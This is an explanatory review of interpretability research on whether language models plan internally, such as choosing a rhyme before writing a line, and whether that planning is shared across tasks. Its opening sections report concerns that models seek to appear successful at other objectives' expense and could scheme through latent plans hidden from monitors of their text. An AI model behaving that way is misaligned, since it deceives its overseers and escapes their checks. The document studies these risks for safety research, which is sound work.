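# Shared planning or task-specific heuristics: what interpretability shows about how language models plan

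## The question and the tools used to study it

Large language models are neural networks that write text one small piece at a time. Developers train them mainly to predict the next piece of text across a large body of existing writing. This training does not obviously lead to planning, but interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside such networks, have found cases in which a model represents something it will write later, and that representation shapes what it writes now. The best-known case is a rhyming couplet, where a candidate rhyme word can be active inside the model before it starts the line that the word would end. Networks that play chess and the puzzle game Sokoban show comparable look-ahead. Researchers do not yet know whether this planning is one ability that a model applies to many tasks or a collection of separate habits that each serve one kind of task.

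Whether language models plan with one shared ability or many separate heuristics affects how much harm an unwanted motive could do. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes models that seek to appear successful across many kinds of task, possibly at the expense of other objectives, and that also have more specific problematic tendencies. The post speculates that much of this behaviour comes from a "kludge of motivations" that performed well in training, and its author does not think it amounts to coherent misaligned goals or intentional sabotage. But if a model has one general planning ability, it might use all of that ability to pursue even a narrow motive, including skills it learned on proofs and software projects. If planning is many separate habits, the model might use only the habits that training happened to attach to the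 motive, and so pursue it clumsily in unfamiliar settings.

A model may do some of this planning in its activations, the numbers its components compute as it runs, without writing it down. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) calls this latent planning and warns that it could let a model scheme, that is, pursue a hidden aim behind cooperative behaviour, without alerting anyone who monitors its text.

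### An argument in three premises

Spelled out, the worry is an argument with three premises:

1. Models have planning machinery, meaning internal components that represent later outputs or states and use them in computing the present output.
2. Unrelated tasks share that machinery.
3. A motivation can set the goal toward which the machinery works.

If all three hold, a motivation that arose in one part of a model's training could direct planning skills the model acquired in the rest of it.

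In *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the picture of a mind that makes this argument natural. Writers on AI alignment often imagine a model as a "goal slot" plus a "goal-pursuing engine", which consists of its model of the world, its ability to reason from ends to means, and its other capabilities. Changing the contents of the slot redirects the engine without altering it. Carlsmith calls this clean goal-directedness. In the messy alternative, behaviour that looks goal-directed emerges from a tangle of impulses and local heuristics, which are rules that give the right answer on many inputs without carrying out the full procedure. The goals are then hard to separate from the beliefs and skills.

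Each premise could be false even if the others are true. A model might have no planning machinery and still produce text that looks planned, because people planned the texts it learned from. Model size may matter, since *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* tested five models from the open Qwen-3 family on simple tasks that could involve planning, and only those with at least 14 billion parameters succeeded consistently. A model might also have separate planning machinery for different tasks, such as rhyme and grammar. Skill at planning rhymes would then be of no use to a motive connected to the grammar machinery. Or a model might have a single shared planner that takes its goal only from the task in the prompt, so that a lasting motivation could not replace that goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) points out that mechanistic studies of goals assume that a goal corresponds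 to a distinct internal state that researchers can measure, and a messy model might have no such state to replace.

Carlsmith gives reasons to expect planning to be partly shared across tasks. People can often reason out how to do a new task well enough on the first try, and an AI that handles diverse tasks at human level should need a similar reusable ability. But pressure to perform quickly in a limited range of settings favours task-specific rules. A bond trader with the right rules of thumb will often beat one who reasons out every trade, although the same rules would fail in cryptocurrency trading. Carlsmith treats the difference between general planning and such rules as a spectrum, and suspects that humans are somewhere in the middle. He also warns that relying partly on such rules doesn't guarantee that an AI is safe, since humans rely on them too and still seek power.

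### How a transformer computes

These are claims about mechanism, and testing them means looking at how the models compute. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and each token occupies a position in the sequence. At every position the model maintains a long vector of numbers, the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token and then passes through a stack of layers. A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Both read the residual stream and add their results back to it, so that

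new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output.

Attention moves information between positions. Each of its several attention heads computes an attention pattern, a set of weights that determines how much the current position draws from each earlier one. The MLP works within a single position and uses many simple units called neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. One such run is called a forward pass. The model selects a token, appends it to the input and runs again, so each output token requires one forward pass.

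A plan that lasts from one token to the next can therefore be stored in the text, when the model writes out its reasoning, or in the activations at an earlier position, which do not change when new tokens arrive and which attention heads can read in every later pass. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In several instances they found important information stored at tokens with little meaning of their own, such as line breaks and full stops.

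### Methods for looking inside

Probing is the simplest way to look for such information. A researcher records activations while the model processes many inputs, then trains a simple classifier to predict some property from those activations alone. If the classifier succeeds on new inputs, information about the property is present at that point in the model. *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a joint post by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three smaller organisations, lists honesty, coordinates in space and time, and the state of a game among the things probes have found. A probe can establish only that the information is present, and the rest of the model may not use it.

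Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. The researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, replaces an activation in one run with the activation from the same place in the other, and measures how the output changes. If the output shifts toward that of the other input, the activation carries information about the difference between the inputs that affects the output. The researcher still can't tell exactly what that information is, because the activation may hold many kinds at once, and the result covers only the inputs tested.

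In steering, the researcher adds a chosen vector to the model's activations, such as one that represents a particular word, or scales an existing representation up or down. A change in the output shows that the representation can influence it. But strong steering can push the activations outside their usual range. The experiment then shows what steering can make the model do, which is weaker evidence about what the model does without it.

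Probing, patching and steering work best when researchers already have a hypothesis to test, and transcoders can help them find one. Single neurons are poor units of study because most respond to several unrelated things, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that researchers train to imitate a model's MLP layers using features, units that each ideally respond to one recognisable concept. Training penalises both errors in reproducing the MLP output and the amount of feature activity, so that few features are active at once. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built a version whose features read the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Their largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token,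 and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent. Transcoders can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for, but the original model may reach its outputs by different steps.

An attribution graph connects these features for one prompt. To build it, the researchers replace the MLPs with the features and hold the attention patterns at their values from the real run. They add error nodes, which are uninterpreted corrections for the gap between the features and the real activations, so that the substitute reproduces the model's output on that prompt exactly. Inside this substitute, the features affect one another linearly. The weight of an arrow between two features is the source's activation times a connection strength, A = a × w, and a feature's input is the sum of the arrows that reach it. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so an algorithm prunes those with little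 influence on the output, and the researchers group similar features by hand. The graph is a hypothesis about how the model got from prompt to output, and researchers have to test it by intervening in the original model. It also covers only one run, so, as the joint post explains, it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general.

### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or by a shortcut memorised from similar sentences. In Lindsey and colleagues' attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals. The capital features and the Texas features together activate features that promote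 "Austin". The researchers also found shortcut reasoning alongside the two-step route.

The researchers then tested the graph in the model itself by setting one group of features at a time to a negative multiple of its normal activation. Suppressing the Dallas group lowered the Texas and Austin groups, left the capitals group largely unaffected, and led the model to output other state capitals. Suppressing the features for "capital" lowered the capitals group and left the Texas group largely unchanged. Suppressing the capitals group led the model to complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

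In the most telling test, Lindsey and colleagues ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". So the Texas features carry the information about which state is at issue, and the later step can take a different state and return its capital. Replacements that were not US states needed a stronger intervention.

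The matching experiment for the premise about motivations would replace the representation of a goal and leave the planner unchanged. If the planner then worked toward the new goal, it would be retargetable. The Dallas result does not settle this, because looking up a capital involves recalling stored facts without any planning.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that lets outsiders draw these graphs for open models. On Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, researchers found the Texas step again, along with paths that ran straight from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues report similar parallel routes on almost every prompt they investigated. Finding a narrow mechanism in a planning task therefore does not prove that the model lacks a general one.

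### Limits of the graphs

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples, including Dallas, from those successes. They call the examples existence proofs and a biased sample, though they tried to settle on each case before running the interventions to confirm it. The examples can show that a planning mechanism operates on some prompt, but they give little idea of how often this happens. An unreadable graph is not evidence that the mechanism is absent, because the tool may have failed.

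The largest gap is attention. The method freezes the attention patterns, so a graph shows what information moved between positions but not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally", and the graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally" but omits the crucial step, in which attention heads attended to that word because "Aunt" came just before it. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph likewise omits how the model selected 1945. This matters especially for planning, because a later pass can reach a plan at an earlier position only through attention. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs, has since launched a version from the group OpenMOSS that also traces attention, but the 2025 graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku do not.

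The interventions are also a weaker check than they appear. When researchers alter a feature across a range of layers, they hold the activations in that range at fixed values, so effects inside the range agree with the graph by construction. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same alteration in the substitute and in the real model, the changes were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies compounded over further layers. Error nodes can block a trace altogether, as they did on a request for malware in scrambled spelling. The work is also slow. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) estimated that it takes a few hours of human effort for prompts of only tens of words.

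Transcoders tend to split a single concept into many narrow features, which makes it harder to tell whether tasks share machinery. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders produced even narrower features. The joint post describes a related distortion in arithmetic. Other researchers had found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add by trigonometric operations, but attribution graphs of the same task showed lookup tables. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard the amount of generality they detect as a lower bound. If two planning tasks use different transcoder features, the transcoder itself may have produced the difference, so a claim that the tasks use separate circuits needs support from a method that does not depend on those features.

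## What counts as planning inside a model

Whether language models have planning machinery depends on what counts as planning, and researchers have used the word for at least four things:

- Predicting a later token. The activations at one position allow an observer to guess a word that the model will write further on.
- Storing information for later. The model computes something at one position that is useful only at a later one.
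- Planning towards a later token. The model represents a word it will write and chooses the words before it to suit.
- Searching among options. The model represents several possible continuations, evaluates them and picks one.

The early studies mostly measured prediction, which is the easiest of these to establish and the weakest evidence of a plan.

### Decoding later words from one position

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested how much a single residual-stream vector reveals about the words after the next one in GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. Their running example is the prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in", which should lead to "New York City". They took the vector at "in", inserted it into the model while it processed an unrelated prompt such as "Tell me something about", and checked whether the model then wrote "New York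 City". The version that worked best replaced the unrelated prompt with ten vectors trained to draw the information out.

With the trained prompt, the researchers recovered the token after the next one more than 48 per cent of the time, compared with 20.1 per cent for a baseline that guessed from the frequencies of adjacent words. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, whereas the next token was easiest to read at the last layer. Accuracy also rose with the model's confidence in its next token, from 26 per cent when confidence was below 30 per cent to 95 per cent when it was above 90. Names that span several tokens were no easier to recover than other text. The sample favours predictable text because the researchers kept only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. They tested one model and looked no further than three tokens past the next one.

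The Madison Square Garden example also shows why the result is hard to interpret. A model about to write "New" probably already represents New York, because that representation leads it to write "New". The same representation predicts "York" and "City". So the vector may contain information about later words only because that information helps predict the next one.

### Information stored on purpose and information useful by accident

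Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) named the two explanations in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* Under pre-caching, the model computes features at one position that are irrelevant to its current prediction but useful for later ones. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that best serve the current prediction also happen to be the ones useful for later predictions.

A model can learn to pre-cache because of the way training works. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total prediction error

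L = L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ,

where Lᵢ is the error at position i. What the model computes at position i affects Lᵢ, and through attention it also affects the errors at later positions. Ordinary training therefore rewards a computation at position i if it reduces an error further on. Wu and colleagues devised a "myopic" form of training that removes this reward, so that the computation at each position improves only for the sake of its own prediction. Later positions can still read whatever they find at earlier ones. The difference in error between an ordinary model and a myopic one measures how much pre-caching helps.

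The first experiment used a task that a small model can hardly do without pre-caching. At each position, a two-layer transformer receives a random number x and a switch. It has to output x if the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the ten preceding numbers if it is on. Computing sin(10x) for the current number is useless at that position, but it makes the sum easy if the switch comes on within the next ten positions. The ordinary model learned to do this. Linear probes found sin(10x) in its activations after the first layer, and a linear probe could not have computed that value from x alone. With the switch on 30 per cent of the time, the ordinary model's error was 0.0030 and the myopic model's was 1.03, compared with 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero. The ordinary model kept pre-caching even when the switch came on 1 per cent of the time, so that about nine in ten of the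 stored values were never needed.

Ordinary text gave a different result. Wu and colleagues trained models with the architecture of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens. The ordinary model reached an error of 3.28 and the myopic one 3.40. A model with no access to information from earlier positions reached only 5.33, so the myopic model got about 94 per cent of the benefit of reading the past without computing anything specifically for later positions. This supports the breadcrumbs hypothesis for small models. But in the Pythia family, tested from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap widened with size, and the researchers judged it no longer negligible at the top of that range. The Pythia comparisons are less clean than the GPT-2 one because those runs started from weights already trained in the ordinary way. Still, since the gap grew with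 size and even 2.8 billion parameters is small by current standards, the GPT-2 result is a poor guide to models in use today.

Pre-caching also differs from planning towards a word. Pre-cached information has no bearing on the current prediction, whereas a plan is supposed to shape the words that come before its goal. A model that anticipates "accountant" and therefore writes "an" is using the later word to get the current one right, which myopic training would also reward. So a small gap between ordinary and myopic models is compatible with a good deal of this kind of planning.

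### Decoding attributes of a whole response

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, extended decoding from the next few tokens to the whole answer. They recorded a model's activations at the end of a prompt, before it had written anything, and trained small neural networks to predict six attributes of the response to come:

- its length in tokens;
- the number of steps in a mathematical solution;
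- which animal would appear in a story;
- which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning;
- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct;
- whether its verdict on a factual claim would match the truth.

Dong and colleagues tested the base and chat versions of four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The probes beat chance on all six attributes. Probes trained on one dataset also worked, less accurately, on another dataset for the same task. In tests on two of the attributes, accuracy was high at the start of the response, lower in the middle and high again near the end, which they interpret as an overview followed by word-by-word writing. They also asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the real lengths, and the chat models did only slightly better. Both did far worse than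 the probes.

Dong and colleagues treat successful probing as sufficient for what they call response planning, which is hard to accept for some of the attributes they probe. Whether an answer will be correct depends on how hard the question is, so a probe that detected difficulty would predict correctness even though models don't plan to answer incorrectly. Similarly, a probe could predict length by detecting the kind of question, since some kinds get longer answers. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established whether the representations influence what the model writes.

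### Two conditions for latent planning

Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that decoding a model's future tokens cannot establish whether it is planning. They imagine a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future tokens, because each number determines all the later ones. But the model only has to add two to the last number. It doesn't need to represent a later number and work towards it. The same problem arises with a model that always outputs the same token.

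They therefore define latent planning by what a representation causes. Given an input of n tokens, a model engages in latent planning if it has a representation of a token or concept t that

1. causes the model to output t at some position n + k, where k > 1 (forward planning); and
2. causes the model to output a context that licenses t (backward planning).

The restriction on k excludes the next token. A context licenses a word if it sets up that word, as "an" does for "accountant".

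In their example, a model can meet the first condition without meeting the second. Suppose it has read "The capital of Texas" and goes on to write "is" and then "Austin". It may already represent Austin at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may prevent it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. If so, the first condition holds. The second requires the Austin representation to cause the word "is", which is unlikely because "is" would follow for any capital. The model would have recalled the answer early without planning towards it. If the Austin representation had led the model to insert a phrase about the city's live music before naming it, the second condition would plausibly hold as well.

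Hanna and Ameisen also ran a causal test of one of the probing results. They repeated the animal experiment, in which a model reads the first sentence of a story and adds a sentence that introduces an animal. For Llama-3-8B, one of the models in the original study, their probe again predicted the animal well. They then replaced all activations at the last token of the prompt with those from another prompt that had led to a different animal. The models wrote the other prompt's animal in fewer than 10 per cent of cases, and in most cases the animal did not change, though Llama-3-8B responded more than the others.

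The information the probe had read therefore mostly did not determine the animal. The test does not rule out a plan elsewhere, since the model could still use the earlier tokens of the prompt. But the stories also show little sign of backward planning. In one, "a small, curious fox" darts into a garage, a description that would fit many other animals.

### Present at a location, or in use there

The animal experiment failed at one place in the prompt, and *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) includes location in its definitions. The paper studies couplets, where the model must predict the rhyming word that ends the second line. A layer and position contain a planning-compatible representation if a probe can decode that word there substantially better than at other positions. A layer and position are a causally active planning site if replacing the activations there with those from a run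 aimed at a different rhyme substantially shifts the output towards that rhyme.

The weaker property, carrying information about a later word, can arise without any plan. If attention heads copy information about the word to be rhymed with to the line break, a probe there will predict the rhyme well even if no later computation uses the copy. Ma and Rui found that in most of the models they tested, the line break of a couplet carried information about the rhyme, but replacing that information had almost no effect. The signal isn't a general property of text, though. On passages from the Pile, a large collection of training text, their linear probes grew steadily less accurate with distance, and eight tokens ahead they did no better than guessing from overall word frequencies.

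Replacing the activations at the word to be rhymed with will change the rhyme in almost any model that rhymes, because the model needs that word to choose a rhyme. The change shows that the model used the earlier word, but not that it had already represented the later one. A changed rhyme also doesn't establish backward planning, since the words leading up to it may be the same ones the model would have written without the intervention.

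### Are the conditions too strict or too loose?

The second of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions may be too strict. Someone who decides on the last word of a toast, then says everything before it exactly as they would have otherwise, has surely planned that word. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* would not count the equivalent in a model as planning. The abstract *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* calls its own, almost identical definition "stringent".

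Hanna and Ameisen defend the second condition by arguing that planning means reasoning about the steps that lead to a goal, which a representation of the goal alone leaves out. Without it, any fact that a model recalls a few words early would be a plan. This seems right for the Texas example. But they concede that it is hard to measure whether a context licenses one particular word, since most contexts suit many. A failure to find backward planning is therefore weaker evidence than a failure to find forward planning.

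Other researchers use weaker criteria. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), a model plans for a later token if it has a feature that promotes that token and also influences the tokens written before it, even if the influence doesn't make those earlier tokens suit the later one any better. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) call planning "successful" only if the intermediate words make the goal more likely. To measure this, they take the second line of a couplet, delete its last word and the entire first line, and check how often the model still ends the line with the right rhyme. This gives a probability that researchers can compare with chance, instead of a yes-or-no answer about licensing. Because these definitions differ, two papers can agree about what a model does but disagree about whether it plans backward.

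The conditions may instead be too loose, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* considers two ways this could happen. First, the feature for "accountant" might raise the probability of "an" directly, only because the two point in similar directions in the model's activations. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by altering the planning features while holding all the others fixed. The effect on the article was much weaker than when the other features could change, so most of it passes through intermediate features, including ones that specifically promote "a" or "an". Second, the model might store "an accountant" as a single long word, in which case writing "an" is just the start of writing that word. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the same models also choose "is" in "there is 1 dog left", a phrase that a model is much less likely to store whole.

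Both replies answer the objections they address. But a model could meet both conditions with a rule that works only for English articles, so meeting them does not show that unrelated tasks share the mechanism.

### Grades of evidence

None of these studies tests for search. A model could satisfy both conditions by writing towards the first candidate it represents, without comparing it with any other. To show search, a study would have to find that the model represents at least two options and evaluates each, and that changing an evaluation changes the choice. Work on look-ahead in a chess-playing network comes closer to this than the work on text does.

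Maar and colleagues cite Kambhampati and colleagues (2024), who argue that a system that takes constant time per token cannot be doing principled reasoning on its own. This argument limits how far the search inside a single pass can grow with the difficulty of a problem. It does not rule out comparing a few candidates, and it has little force against simpler planning. Maar and colleagues note that people plan ahead when they speak, even though their general planning ability is limited.

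The table orders the claims roughly by how much each one requires of a model. The more demanding claims do not always imply the less demanding ones, because a model can plan backward without pre-caching anything.

| Grade | What it claims | Test that earns it |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | Information about a later token or attribute is present at some position | A probe or transplanted vector predicts it better than a simple baseline, as in the work of Pal and colleagues and Dong and colleagues |
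| Pre-cached | The model computes information that is useful only later | Ordinary training beats myopic training, or a value turns up where it cannot help the current prediction, as Wu and colleagues found in their artificial task |
| Forward planning | A representation of the later token causes the model to write it | Removing or replacing the representation changes the later token in the predicted direction |
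| Backward planning | The same representation also shapes the words before that token | Replacing it changes those words to ones that suit the new token better than the old |
| Search | The model compares several options and chooses one | Researchers find the options and an evaluation of each, and changing an evaluation changes the choice |

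## Whether models choose a rhyme before writing the line

A rhyming couplet is a convenient test of planning because the first line fixes the sound that must end the second but leaves the rest of the second line open. A model could write the second line without planning for the rhyme and choose a rhyming word only when it reaches the end, or it could choose the word first and write a line that leads up to it. Both methods can produce the same couplet, so researchers have to look inside the model to tell which one it used.

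### The carrot couplet

Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to improvise its rhymes, choosing the rhyming word only when it reached the end of the line. They gave the model the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and they drew an attribution graph for "rabbit". If the model had improvised, features for the rhyme and features for the meaning would have combined at the end of the line to promote "rabbit".

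An important part of the graph turned out to lie at the newline, the token for the line break, which the model processes before it writes any of the second line. The route runs as follows:

1. Features active on "it", the last token of the first line, activate features for the sounds "eet", "it" and "et".
2. The sound features activate features for words that could end the second line, including "rabbit" and "habit". These word features are active at the newline.
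3. At the end of the second line, the "rabbit" features activate other features that promote "rabbit" as the next token.

Two candidate words were active at once, as they would be at the start of a search, but the researchers describe no step in which the model compares them.

They then drew a second graph, for the word "like" in the middle of the line. The same "rabbit" features appear in it, and they promote features usually active just before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline, the model wrote a different transition that suits "habit". Maar and colleagues give the altered line as "His hunger was a powerful habit". Removing one planned word therefore changed both the last word and the words leading up to it, as backward planning requires.

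To find which token holds the plan, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem, repeating this at each token in turn. The last word changed only when they intervened at the newline. Suppression could hardly have worked elsewhere, because the "rabbit" and "habit" features are inactive at the other tokens. Adding "green" elsewhere also failed, which is more informative because it suggests that the model retrieves a planned word from the newline in particular.

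The researchers also injected "rabbit" and "green" at the newline in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model originally ended its line with "night". With "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither line rhymes with "light", so the injected word overrode the rhyme. Some lines made little sense, such as one about a bot "who tried to be helpful and green".

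The injections show that Claude 3.5 Haiku can write towards a word that researchers place at the newline. They are weaker evidence that the model normally puts a word there itself. Suppressing "rabbit" is better evidence, because the model had put that word there, but the published account of how the middle of the line changed is based on one couplet. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Their transcoder may lack features for some of the words, or the model may not always plan.

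### Three verdicts on open models

Outsiders cannot repeat these experiments because Anthropic has not released the model's weights. In 2026 three studies examined the question in open models, and their conclusions seem hard to reconcile. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning a "universal mechanism", present in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports that Qwen-3 models use little planning in couplets and that even the larger ones seldom plan far ahead. Ma and Rui tested 14 models and found only one, Gemma-3-27B, that stores a rhyme at the newline and relies on it there.

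The three studies differ in where they intervened, how they measured the effect on the words before the rhyme, and what they count as planning. The choice of models does not explain their disagreement, because all three included Qwen-3 models and two also tested Gemma 3 and Llama 3.

### Steering at the end of the first line

The largest of the three experiments is the one by Maar and colleagues, who tested 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They used ten rhyme families, groups of words that share an ending such as "-ing" or "-ight", and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each. They ran 85 of these lines through a model and averaged its activations at one position, either the last word of the line or the newline after it. The vector that steers from rhyme family A to rhyme family B is

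steering vector = 1.5 × (average activation for B − average activation for A).

The factor of 1.5 makes up for imprecision in the averages. The researchers added the vector at one layer and one position while the model completed the 20 remaining lines, 50 times each. For every model and pair of families, they kept the layer and position that worked best.

Steering at the last word worked in all 23 models. Gemma2 9B, for example, followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing" when it wasn't steered, and with "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when it was steered towards "-ight". Most of the models ended on the target rhyme about as often as they rhymed correctly without steering. The main exceptions were two base models, from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families, that rhymed poorly even without steering.

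The more sceptical studies found much the same thing. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines on 43 topics and had Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters complete the couplets. The 14-billion model produced a strict rhyme about 60 per cent of the time, or about 80 per cent counting lines where only the vowel matched. They then suppressed the transcoder features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line and amplified rhyme features from another couplet. The 8- and 14-billion models switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, which they count as forward planning.

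Ma and Rui used activation patching, replacing the activations at the last word with those from a line ending in a different sound. This redirected the rhyme in every model family they tested, from roughly 3 billion parameters upwards. When they patched all layers at once, the redirection rate was 76 per cent in Qwen3-32B, 75 per cent in Llama-3.1-70B and 85 per cent in Gemma-3-27B. Control runs using activations from an unrelated sentence about the weather, or a vector of zeros, almost never produced the other rhyme. So the effect depends on which word the activations come from, not just on disturbing the model.

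### A changed cue or a changed plan

These results show that the models use the last word of the first line, but not that they have already chosen a word to rhyme with it. Steering at "brick" may work like replacing the word with "train" in the text. The activations at that word encode its sound, and the steering vector is the average difference between activations on lines that end in one sound and lines that end in another. Adding it could lead the model to treat the first line as if it ended in "-ain". The model could still wait until the end of the second line to look up that sound and pick a word.

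The layers where the interventions work support this explanation. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the last word typically works in the lower layers. Some of the successful patches that Ma and Rui give as examples are at layers 0, 1 and 2, where the model has done little beyond encoding the word, so patching there is very close to editing the text. In one example, a line ends "alone into the dark", and they patched in the activation for "night" at layer 0. The model finished the couplet with "and then she saw a strange and eerie light".

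Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models look up the rhyme sound partway through the second line. They drew attribution graphs for up to 100 successful couplets per model, including one in which Qwen-3 14B answered "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The model starts the second line with little sign of planning. About halfway through, features that signal the approaching end of a line of verse become active. They cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line, where other features mark that a line of verse ended. The heads then bring the features for the "-ayed" sound into the second line, and these eventually lead to "laid".

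Their interventions confirmed the main steps. Amplifying the features for an approaching line end made all but the smallest model rhyme more than two tokens early, sometimes with several rhymes in a row, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Suppressing the features that mark the end of the first line cut those models' rhyming rate below 20 per cent on couplets they had all rhymed correctly before, though the text remained fluent.

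Successful steering at the last word isn't evidence against planning either. A model could look up the sound several times as it writes and let it influence the words before the rhyme, which would be planning backward without storing anything new. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers need to look at the newline and the words in the middle of the line.

### What the newline adds

The newline has no sound, so any information about the rhyme there must come from elsewhere in the model. Ma and Rui first looked for this information with linear probes trained on 1,000 couplets and tested on 200. They compared how accurately probes could predict the eventual rhyming word from the newline and from the first token of the second line. In Gemma-3, the newline's accuracy advantage grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen-3 and Llama-3, the advantage was indistinguishable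 from zero up to 8 billion parameters and clear in the largest models.

Ma and Rui then used patching to test whether the models use this information. In one pair of prompts, the first line is "She felt a sudden sense of fright" or the same line ending in "fear", and the second line begins "and hoped that". They copied the newline activation from one run into the other and recorded how often the rhyme switched to that of the run the activation came from. In Gemma-3-27B the rate peaked at 63 per cent at layer 33. Patching the last word of the first line worked in that model's early layers and lost most of its effect around layer 30, just as patching the newline began to work. Ma and Rui call this a handoff from the last word to the newline as the place the model reads the rhyme from.

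Only Gemma-3-27B showed a handoff. When Ma and Rui patched the newline at all layers at once, the rhyme changed in 67 per cent of completions from Gemma-3-27B, 2 per cent from Llama-3.1-70B and 1 per cent from Qwen3-32B. The figure for Gemma-3-27B is uncertain because the experiment used only five pairs of prompts, and the rate at layer 33 varied from 40 to 90 per cent between pairs.

Ma and Rui found the same pattern when they repeated the test with steering vectors built in the same way as those of Maar and colleagues, so the choice of patching over steering does not explain the result. Steering at the newline produced the target rhyme in 85 to 95 per cent of completions from Gemma 3 27B across layers 30 to 40, and had no effect beyond noise in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B. Maar and colleagues had found a pronounced effect at the newline in only two models, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma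 and Rui did not test Gemma 2, so finding the effect in only one model is consistent with the earlier result.

Both studies also identified attention heads that help carry the rhyme, either to the newline or from it into the second line. In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui looked for heads that carry the rhyme to the newline. Patching any single head had no effect. They then patched together the five heads that attend most strongly from the newline to the last word of the first line, passing on only the information from that word. This changed the rhyme in 57 per cent of completions, about 90 per cent of the effect of replacing the whole activation. Patching randomly chosen heads had no effect. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues looked for heads that carry the rhyme from the end of the first line into the second. They steered the model at the newline and measured how far its preference shifted from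 its original continuation to a new one. They then removed the steering and gave only two heads the outputs they had produced under it. This reproduced between 59 and 93 per cent of the shift in the four couplets they examined.

The two heads attend to both the last word and the newline throughout the second line, but they affect the next word only at certain points, usually towards the end. Later layers convert the rhyme information into specific words. Gemma3 27B also uses both positions. When the researchers blocked its attention to just one of them, it still rhymed and planned well, and its rhyming broke down only when they blocked both. This redundancy probably explains why steering the newline is slightly less effective than steering the last word, since the unaltered rhyme can still reach the second line directly from the last word.

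The newline in these models may hold only a copy of the rhyme sound, rather than a choice of word as it appears to in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The five heads in Gemma-3-27B attend mostly to the last word, and replacing the outputs of the MLPs at the newline had no effect on the rhyme, as one would expect if the model were mainly copying. Maar and colleagues ran a more direct test with "night" and "light", which share a sound, so a vector carrying only the sound could not favour one over the other. Steering the newline changed the probability of a particular word by at most 20 per cent in Gemma2 9B and 50 per cent in Gemma3 27B. The larger model therefore seems to hold some information about the word itself. But the vectors came from a handful of prompts, and the researchers report the result for a single test line.

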